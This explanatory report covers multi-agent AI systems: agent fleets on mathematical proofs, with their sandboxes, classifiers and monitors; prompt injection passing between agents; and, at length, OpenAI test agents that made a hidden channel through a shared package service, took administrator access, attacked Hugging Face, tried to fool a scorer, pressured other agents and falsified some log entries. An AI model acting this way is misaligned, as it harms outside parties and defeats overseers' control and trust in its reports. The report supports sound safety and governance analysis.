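A second task in the same experiment shows how a group can lose information its members have. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw the same facts in favour of a wrong candidate, and each also saw a few of the facts in favour of the right one. Together they had enough information to choose correctly, but they did so only 18% of the time, worse than guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. When an agent and its four teammates all named the wrong candidate,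 the agent switched its answer only 4.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model by current standards, and stronger ones may share facts better. But the same loss could occur in a system like Research when a detail that one subagent finds seems unimportant until combined with what another has found.

Adding an agent to check the work doesn't necessarily prevent harmful actions either. Yang and Shi counted conversations that failed after an agent made a database change it should not have made. Single agents had 55 such failures in 1,950 conversations and teams had 43, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The policy adviser could give advice only when the lead agent asked for it, and it could not stop a change. A company that wanted the adviser to serve as a safeguard would need to let it block changes.

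In a team of agents, a prompt injection can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose a subagent reads a web page with planted instructions and repeats them in its findings. The lead agent never saw the page, so it may have no indication that the instructions came from an outsider. If the lead agent can also open the user's files, the instructions have reached an agent with more access than the one that read the page. A tester who shows the page to one agent and watches only that agent would miss this.

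Results for one team of agents may not carry over to a slightly different one. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. Anthropic used its stronger model as the lead agent, but when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus, teams with strong subagents did slightly better. With Anthropic's models, a strong lead agent with weak subagents scored 37%, while a weak lead agent with strong subagents scored 42%. A company that switches to cheaper subagents may therefore lose more performance than a test of the lead agent would suggest.

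The company that runs a team of agents can test for these problems because it controls all the agents and can read their messages. For example, it could insert a false finding into one subagent's report and count how often that finding reaches the final answer. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed a model, a prompt or the number of subagents. Users can't run such tests because they see only the finished report.

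## Fleets of a thousand and ten thousand agents under one owner

Kim and colleagues never ran more than nine agents together. In the second half of 2026, two companies ran teams more than a hundred times as large on math problems. Anthropic had 1,000 agents rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI used about 10,000 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids move. Each company owned all its agents and the links between them, and both projects succeeded. In October, OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical results, almost all from one agent working alone.

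### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Like other proofs written for people, it skips steps that experts find obvious. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a programming language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it.

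Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes the first complete formalisation of the theorem, which dozens of agents wrote over 11 days in August 2026. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. Its graph links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can see which unproved ones are ready to work on. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, also occasionally told the agents what to do first.

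In a second experiment, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, removed the platform and the researcher's guidance. They gave 1,000 agents a list of 60 statements, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also gave them the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first project. One agent, the lead, was told to divide the work among 999 helpers.

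The agents kept track of the project in a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. A database suits this better than an ordinary file because it can handle many agents writing at once. If two helpers try to claim the same statement at the same time, the database can assign it to one and reject the other's claim. Each helper wrote its proof in its own sandbox, checked it with Lean and submitted it to a shared file store, where a grader checked it again.

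The lead agent handed out the work, but the database linked all the agents to one another. A false note in the database could have misled hundreds of helpers, though it could not have made a faulty proof pass the grader.

When Zhang and colleagues ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. A trial with ten agents might never have revealed this problem. The team solved it by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

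| | First formalisation | Second formalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Lead agent and shared database |
| Guidance from a researcher | Occasional | None during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines of code | About 1.9 million lines |

The second team was about nine times as fast and used a third of the tokens, but it also had a newer model and a head start from the first team's work. So the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from having more agents. Two billion tokens would cost about $100,000 at $50 per million output tokens, the list price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is only a rough estimate, since Anthropic ran its own model.

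No researcher directed the agents, but a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The sandboxes had no internet access. Each connected to the outside only through a gateway that carried requests to the model, the database and the file store, so Anthropic could have stopped all 1,000 agents by closing the gateway.

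### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach unlimited speed within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it found a solution to the problem. On 1 September 2026, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They set a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the unsolved ones. They divided the model's agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down, so the researchers did not have to guess which was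 true.

Nearly 100 agents then worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem and proved that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can break down. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. They later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared this to a bumblebee carrying pollen, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

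A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start. The proof describes a shrinking, spinning vortex that speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the argument in Lean and verify it. Cook (2026) guesses in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours of work. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, so his estimate indicates only the scale of the time saved.

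While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, 65 times as many tokens as the second Fermat team. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) calculates that 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. OpenAI used another 170 billion tokens on the other problems it attempted, including Euler.

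These agents had more human direction than the second Fermat team, although there were ten times as many of them. OpenAI's researchers decided which problems should get more agents, carried ideas between groups, and switched the agents partway through to a version of the model with more training. The result is evidence of what a large fleet can do when experts steer it, but weaker evidence about whether it can organise itself.

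### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying a related approach for about a year with the help of Anthropic's models. Scientific American reports that on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down. Their proof covers a fluid with an outside force acting on it, whereas OpenAI's Euler proof covers a fluid without one.

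Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had been using a particular method. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says it realised only later that the rumour was about these two mathematicians. It also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the pair released it. OpenAI contacted the pair after verifying its own proof, offered a joint announcement and acknowledged that they had solved the forced Euler problem first.

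OpenAI also wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Axios says this raises a question of trust for any researcher who uses an AI company's tools on unpublished work. The Lean check can't settle whether the pair's data contributed, because it shows only that the proof is valid, not where the ideas came from. Even a complete set of trajectories would show only what the agents read during the run. An investigator would need OpenAI's training records to learn what had shaped the model beforehand.

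### Why a proof checker suits a large fleet

The first Fermat proof combined 29,500 smaller theorems. Suppose each had a one in a thousand chance of containing an error that nobody noticed. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 29,500 were sound would be

0.999^29,500 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹³

or less than one in a trillion. A careful human reviewer would do better than one error per thousand, but people would have to read all 13 million lines. Lean makes the project possible because it rejects a faulty step regardless of which agent wrote it or how convincing the explanation sounds.

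A checker also lets an owner use agents that nearly always fail. If 10,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a proof, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. Without a checker, somebody would have to pick the few correct answers out of 10,000 plausible ones.

An agent could still try to cheat by proving an easier statement or by adding an assumption that makes the theorem trivial. A second program, Comparator, checks that the submission proves the intended statement. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI on mathematics, its own checks require people to trust Lean's central checking program, Comparator and Comparator's sandbox, but not the agent. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the first proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing steps.

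People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns of possible errors in its set of 68 problems, 18 of which AI translated into Lean. But reading one short statement is far less work than reading the proof.

Software has weaker checks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system, at a cost of $20,000. Building Linux is a demanding test, but a compiler that passes it may still make mistakes with other programs.

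Other work has no automatic check. In the earlier example of a retailer's customer records, no program could determine from the database whether two people with the same name and address were father and son. More agents would produce more merged records, and employees would have to check each one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus has made a similar point about cancer research and military strategy.

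Mathematics also divides into pieces with clear boundaries, since one agent can prove a statement without knowing how the others will use it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In its experiments, Anthropic observed coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among Claude agents. The Fermat result therefore may not mean that 1,000 agents could run a company's purchasing department.

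### Hundreds of results from single agents

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, far too little to pay for 10,000 agents.

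The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 234, which is 6% of the problems attempted. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, still hundreds of times less than Navier–Stokes.

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some results also depend on one another. A proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other papers in the release, so an error in either could undermine it, even if a different agent wrote each paper.

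The release at least shows how often the model failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and leave out failures. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the benchmark's problems and four other AI systems solved none. OpenAI used different problems, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

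The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of what an AI system can do. It says more about how much computation the owner is willing to spend at once. In Clark (2026), *Import AI 475*, the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of agent swarms leads to the conclusion that their main advantage is speed. In one of his examples, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well, but because they worked in parallel they could finish in half the time. The relationship can be written as

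effective tokens = T × n^λ

where n is the number of agents, T is the number of tokens each one uses, and λ (lambda) measures how much of their work adds up. If λ were 1, ten agents would achieve as much as one agent with ten times the tokens. Ord's estimate is that they achieve as much as one agent with three to five times the tokens.

If the same rule held for 10,000 agents, they would accomplish as much as one agent using between 81 (3⁴) and 625 (5⁴) times as many tokens as each of them. One agent working at the same pace would need between 10 months and 6 years to match the fleet's 88 hours. This estimate goes far beyond Ord's four-agent example, and a single agent might lose track of its work long before it finished. But it shows why a company in a hurry might pay for a fleet even when most of the tokens are wasted.

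Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large fleets will bring dramatic gains in capability. The October results partly support him, because a better model made a fleet unnecessary for hundreds of problems. But they don't show that one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's account describes no attempt by a single agent with the same budget, and its model was still improving between September and October. One of the most important October results, a 199-page proof about the distribution of prime numbers, also came from outside the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of computation.

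### Should the law limit the size of a fleet?

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms because agents need human supervision to behave well, people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten, and the potential for mischief seems to grow with the number of agents. His main example is the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate. Wright (2026) reports similar calls in *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation*.

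Davenport also cites the Navier–Stokes fleet, saying that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its agents had accessed a researcher's data. But OpenAI's admission concerned only data that might have helped train the model.

Nobody could follow either fleet closely. Reading the Navier–Stokes agents' 2.7 million messages at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work. OpenAI's researchers instead relied on Codex to summarize what the groups had found. Such a summary can help them choose a promising idea, but it may leave out an agent's attempt to get around a restriction.

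The figure of ten is harder to defend. The second Fermat team's agents each wrote about 19 tokens per second on average, while a person who reads 250 words a minute takes in five or six tokens per second. A supervisor could not read everything that even one agent wrote, so people have to rely on summaries, alerts and spot checks. How many agents they can supervise depends on how good those are and how much harm a missed action could do.

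In the Fermat project, the sandboxes limited that harm whether or not anyone was watching. An agent that misbehaved could damage the team's files or database, but it could not reach a stranger's computer unless it broke through the sandbox or the gateway. Lean protected the quality of the proof but could not stop an agent from attacking something on its way to a correct answer, so the fleet also needed the classifier and the monitor. Both can make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues say that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

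OpenAI says it applied the same monitoring and isolation to the Navier–Stokes fleet as to its other tests of frontier models. The agents could look things up in a stored copy of the internet, which didn't let them send anything to live websites. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't explain what the monitoring covered or whether it flagged anything, so outsiders have much less reason to believe that the fleet behaved well than that its proof is correct.

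A legal limit would also have to define a swarm. If it counted only agents that are meant to communicate, it would have missed the ones that broke into Hugging Face. If it counted every agent a company runs at the same time, it could cover separate coding agents used by thousands of customers, or OpenAI's attempts at 4,000 mathematics problems. Either way, it would have allowed the single agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

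Davenport's proposal does have the advantage of simplicity, because an inspector can count agents more easily than test a sandbox. A cap would also slow a fleet whose other safeguards had failed. A more precise rule would tie the permitted number to what the agents can reach. It could allow 1,000 agents in sandboxes without internet access, for example, and far fewer with passwords to live systems. To enforce it, inspectors would need to run their own tests on the sandboxes, because a company may not know that its sandbox has a hole until an agent finds it.

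## OpenAI's test agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It gave each agent its own sandbox and intended the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a service that all the sandboxes could reach, used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and began to divide up work. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The separate agents had become a multi-agent system, although nobody at OpenAI had built one. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until a week after the attack ended.

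Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which the company summarised in a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

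### The test and the service its agents shared

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block such work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

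Some of the tasks, 30% to 40% by ExploitGym's estimate, are impossible because the flaw gives an attacker no way to reach the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one they had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the discussion.

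The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program that stores packages inside the company's network. The agents all used the same copy of it, and an agent looking for a package could see traces of what other agents had been doing.

### From the first note to the alarm

The earliest known message dates from two months before the attack, when the research model was still in training.

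| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note in the package service, asking others for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service | Responders traced an alert to the test; on-call staff advised that it could continue |
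| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brought the service down | OpenAI closed some security holes and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI restarted its security tests |
| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them | No known response |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
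| 16–17 July | Agents continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test, connect it to Hugging Face and announce its role |

People at OpenAI had seen the message board twice before the attack. The responders in June worked out that agents were using the package service to communicate. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or realise what it meant. They repaired the service and let the test resume.

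OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, and the repair erased the messages without removing what the model had learned. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had become much more common as training went on. Agents were communicating again within a day of the restart.

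During the attack, agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped. This can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

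OpenAI could have halted the test at any time, but nobody there was watching for this kind of behavior. The company already had monitors that check the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How the agents organised themselves

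The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task in the test, so they could all then have submitted their flags and passed.

They did not, because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym. The paper describes a scorer that also checks whether an agent got its flag by using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but most of what the agents did over the following days, including the attack, was an attempt to get past one.

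About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes. Wijk and colleagues call the second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of its name removed. It became an important coordinator, sending other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

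But it was never in sole command, and other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. Projects could also continue after the agents that started them ran out of budget, because the notes stayed on the board.

The agents developed rules for avoiding conflicts. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared file, call a "hold" on an activity or "veto" another agent's plan. In one case a file disappeared and its owner did not reply. A teammate announced a countdown and, when no veto came, restored the file from a backup. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

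The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Others ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. But at least one agent accepted a signature without checking it.

The group got some results that no single agent could have got alone. An agent shuts down after it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer handled that answer. Using the board, agents near the end of their budgets could submit first and leave behind a way to report on the scorer to agents still running. Many attempts failed, but one eventually revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An agent that ran such an experiment could lose its own score, so PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, and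 some recruiters put heavy pressure on reluctant agents.

Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much this coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The group was far more effective at breaking into another company than at passing the test. By 13 July it had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and several agents had crashed their own runs while experimenting. An agent that had simply submitted its flag on the first night would have done better.

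### Why agents that knew better joined in

The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. More than 90% of them joined the attack. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was not part of their assignment. One gave its reason for carrying on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it."

Other agents' instructions could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it had no permission to attack an outside company. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, though the second had no more right to give permission than the first. Testing the agents separately could have shown the hesitation but not how easily another agent could overcome it. Similarly, Vaid found that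 agents cheat more after seeing a teammate cheat.

A few agents refused to take part. Others joined but set limits. For example, when one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that tried. Some agents noted that they had no user to tell. A reporting channel in the harness would have removed that obstacle, though agents that regarded reporting as someone else's job might not have used it.

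These agents ran with fewer safeguards than the ones OpenAI sells. OpenAI created an evaluation after the incident and found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. This is good evidence that the July rates don't apply directly to ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about what ChatGPT's agents would do after finding a thousand other agents on a message board, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in the new evaluation could communicate.

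### Two accounts of the same attack

The two reports cover different ground, and each contains information that the other lacks.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From the first stray file on 20 April to the response in late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all data from 7 July onwards |
| Evidence | The company's own systems, training records and transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board |
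| Main subject | Security failures, causes in training, and repairs | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Who controlled the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI disagrees with METR and Redwood Research about why the agents attacked. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement, on 21 July, that the models were trying to obtain solutions to the test, and its August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to METR and Redwood Research, the agents could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to trick the scorer.

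The investigators' evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 also showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Roughly 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly seeking solutions or records. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had little time to check its work, so the exact shares are uncertain. Their broad conclusion, that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, is still more convincing than OpenAI's, because the agents had known how to produce the flags for days. It implies that hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

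The reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents falsified their own records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All the entries they found were small trials, and they saw no sign that an agent had falsified entries to hide something important, although they can't rule it out. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report reconciles them. Testers who judge agents by their transcripts need copies that the agents can't alter.

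Neither report includes the prompt the agents received, an omission Forlini points out in OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues say only that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended flaw, so outsiders can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to go further.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could cover and agreed with them on seven questions. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called on AI companies in late July to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Its proposal included how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, but the agreement with OpenAI left out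 both.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computation free. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear.

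Critics said that OpenAI should not call this an independent investigation. They objected to its narrow scope, to the use of a model that had been involved, and above all to OpenAI's power over the text. They argued that a company has too much influence over what people write if it can cut passages and decide whether to invite them back. One critic wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

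Wijk and colleagues had anticipated much of this. In their report, they set out the terms and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without the AI analysis.

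They can also show that their data improved. After the second visit, they had transcripts for only about 30% of the messages related to the attack. When they said so in their draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied many more. They then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had produced them. This is a strong answer to the suspicion that OpenAI gave them a misleading selection, but it doesn't address the complaint about scope. Between 13 and 19 July the agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened there.

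### Is it a fault for agents to communicate?

OpenAI says communication between agents is not a problem in itself. It trains its models to hand work to other agents through an official tool, and fleets linked this way have produced the mathematical proofs described earlier. It thinks the trouble in July was that agents with different tasks found their own channel and took on goals from one another without checking where those goals came from.

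That distinction is reasonable, because a company that designs a link can read the messages, limit what they may contain and close the link. In July nobody at OpenAI was doing any of these things.

But the two kinds of communication are harder to separate in training. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of looking for improvised channels grew out of their training with the official tool. The skill that makes a model useful in a team also makes it more likely to team up with other agents when its developer wants it to work alone. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it has removed Artifactory from the research environment where the test ran. Removing Artifactory is the more dependable measure because it works even if the training fails.

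### Why a shared service is a link

Reid and colleagues count a shared service as a link if one agent can change something there and another can notice the change, whatever the service is for. OpenAI designed its package service to deliver software, but the service met both conditions from the start. In Kim and colleagues' notation, the service was part of the shared environment E, so the test had links even though its communication pattern C was empty.

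Agents can affect one another through a shared service without writing messages. When heavy use brought down the package service on 4 July, even agents that had never seen the message board could no longer install packages. Agents can also affect one another when their runs don't overlap in time. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

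A tester can check for such links before the real test begins, for example by leaving a harmless marker from inside one sandbox and seeing whether an agent in another can find it. If it can, the tester could give each run its own copy of the service or give agents read-only access. Private copies for tens of thousands of agents would cost more, and installing the necessary packages in advance may be cheaper for some tests.

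### What links do to a test score

Testers run an agent many times because the average of many results is more reliable than a single one. This works best if the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no influence on another. Suppose that n runs each have a score with variance σ², and that every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

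For m independent runs, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 runs and a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000/100.9, or about ten. If half the runs succeed, a tester who assumes independence would report a success rate of 50%, give or take 3 percentage points, but the true margin would be about 31 points. More runs would hardly help, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here.

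The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration and was not measured in the incident. The formula also assumes that every pair of runs is equally correlated, but in July most of the agents never joined the board. The test combined one large linked group with many thousands of separate runs, so the damage to its overall score would depend on how much the linked agents' results differed from the rest.

Runs can fail the same tasks without being linked. If a model never learned some technique, all its agents will fail the tasks that require it, and the test is supposed to reveal that. A link, by contrast, lets something that happened in one run change the result of another. Once one agent had posted a way to produce every flag, any agent that read the post could have passed a task it couldn't solve itself. The average would then have been imprecise and also wrong in a way that more runs could not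 correct, because it would no longer have measured what one agent can do alone.

Links between agents also make rare behaviour matter more. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would try to start a message board. A trial with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a test with 20,000 would have about an 86% chance. If the runs are separate, the result is one odd trajectory among 20,000. If they share a service, other agents can join in once they find the first message, without having to think of the idea themselves.

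## Agents of different companies under shared rules

OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face by stopping its own test, because it owned every agent that took part. When the agents in a system belong to different companies, nobody has that power, so the companies have to rely on shared rules, if there are any.

### What "spanning vendors" can mean

People use the phrase "spanning vendors" for three arrangements with different risks.

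One owner may combine models from several vendors and can still read every message and stop every agent. The models may catch fewer of one another's mistakes than the owner hopes, because they often make the same ones. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, they would match by chance a third of the time.

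They also describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people kept telling them it did not exist.

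Several owners may use the same model, which is likely when three model families supply most of the market. Each owner knows its own supplier but not the others', so nobody can tell how many agents share a weakness unless shared rules require companies to disclose which models they use. The agents may also act in unison without communicating. Suppose many people have agents that shop for insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it overnight. It raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all leave for the next cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too.

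If the agents have different owners and run on different models, they are less likely to make the same mistakes but more likely to misunderstand each other. A buyer's agent might take a delivery date to mean the day the goods arrive, while the supplier's agent means the day they leave the warehouse. One agent may also be better at negotiating. Neither company can examine the other's agent to find out, which is also true when agents with different owners run on the same model.

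### Three levels of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they may write together or take from a platform such as an online marketplace. An open environment has no central authority, and an agent may deal with unfamiliar agents that have not agreed to any rules.

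The level changes how people can do four kinds of work. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agent that caused it and the principal behind that agent. Authorisation means making sure an agent acts only as its principal allows. Oversight means people can follow what agents do and step in. Evaluation means testing whether the system is fit for its purpose.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
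|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The owner can piece events together from its own logs | Each company holds part of the record, so they need common agent identities and a log that nobody can secretly alter | No authority issues identities, so an agent can misbehave and return under a new name |
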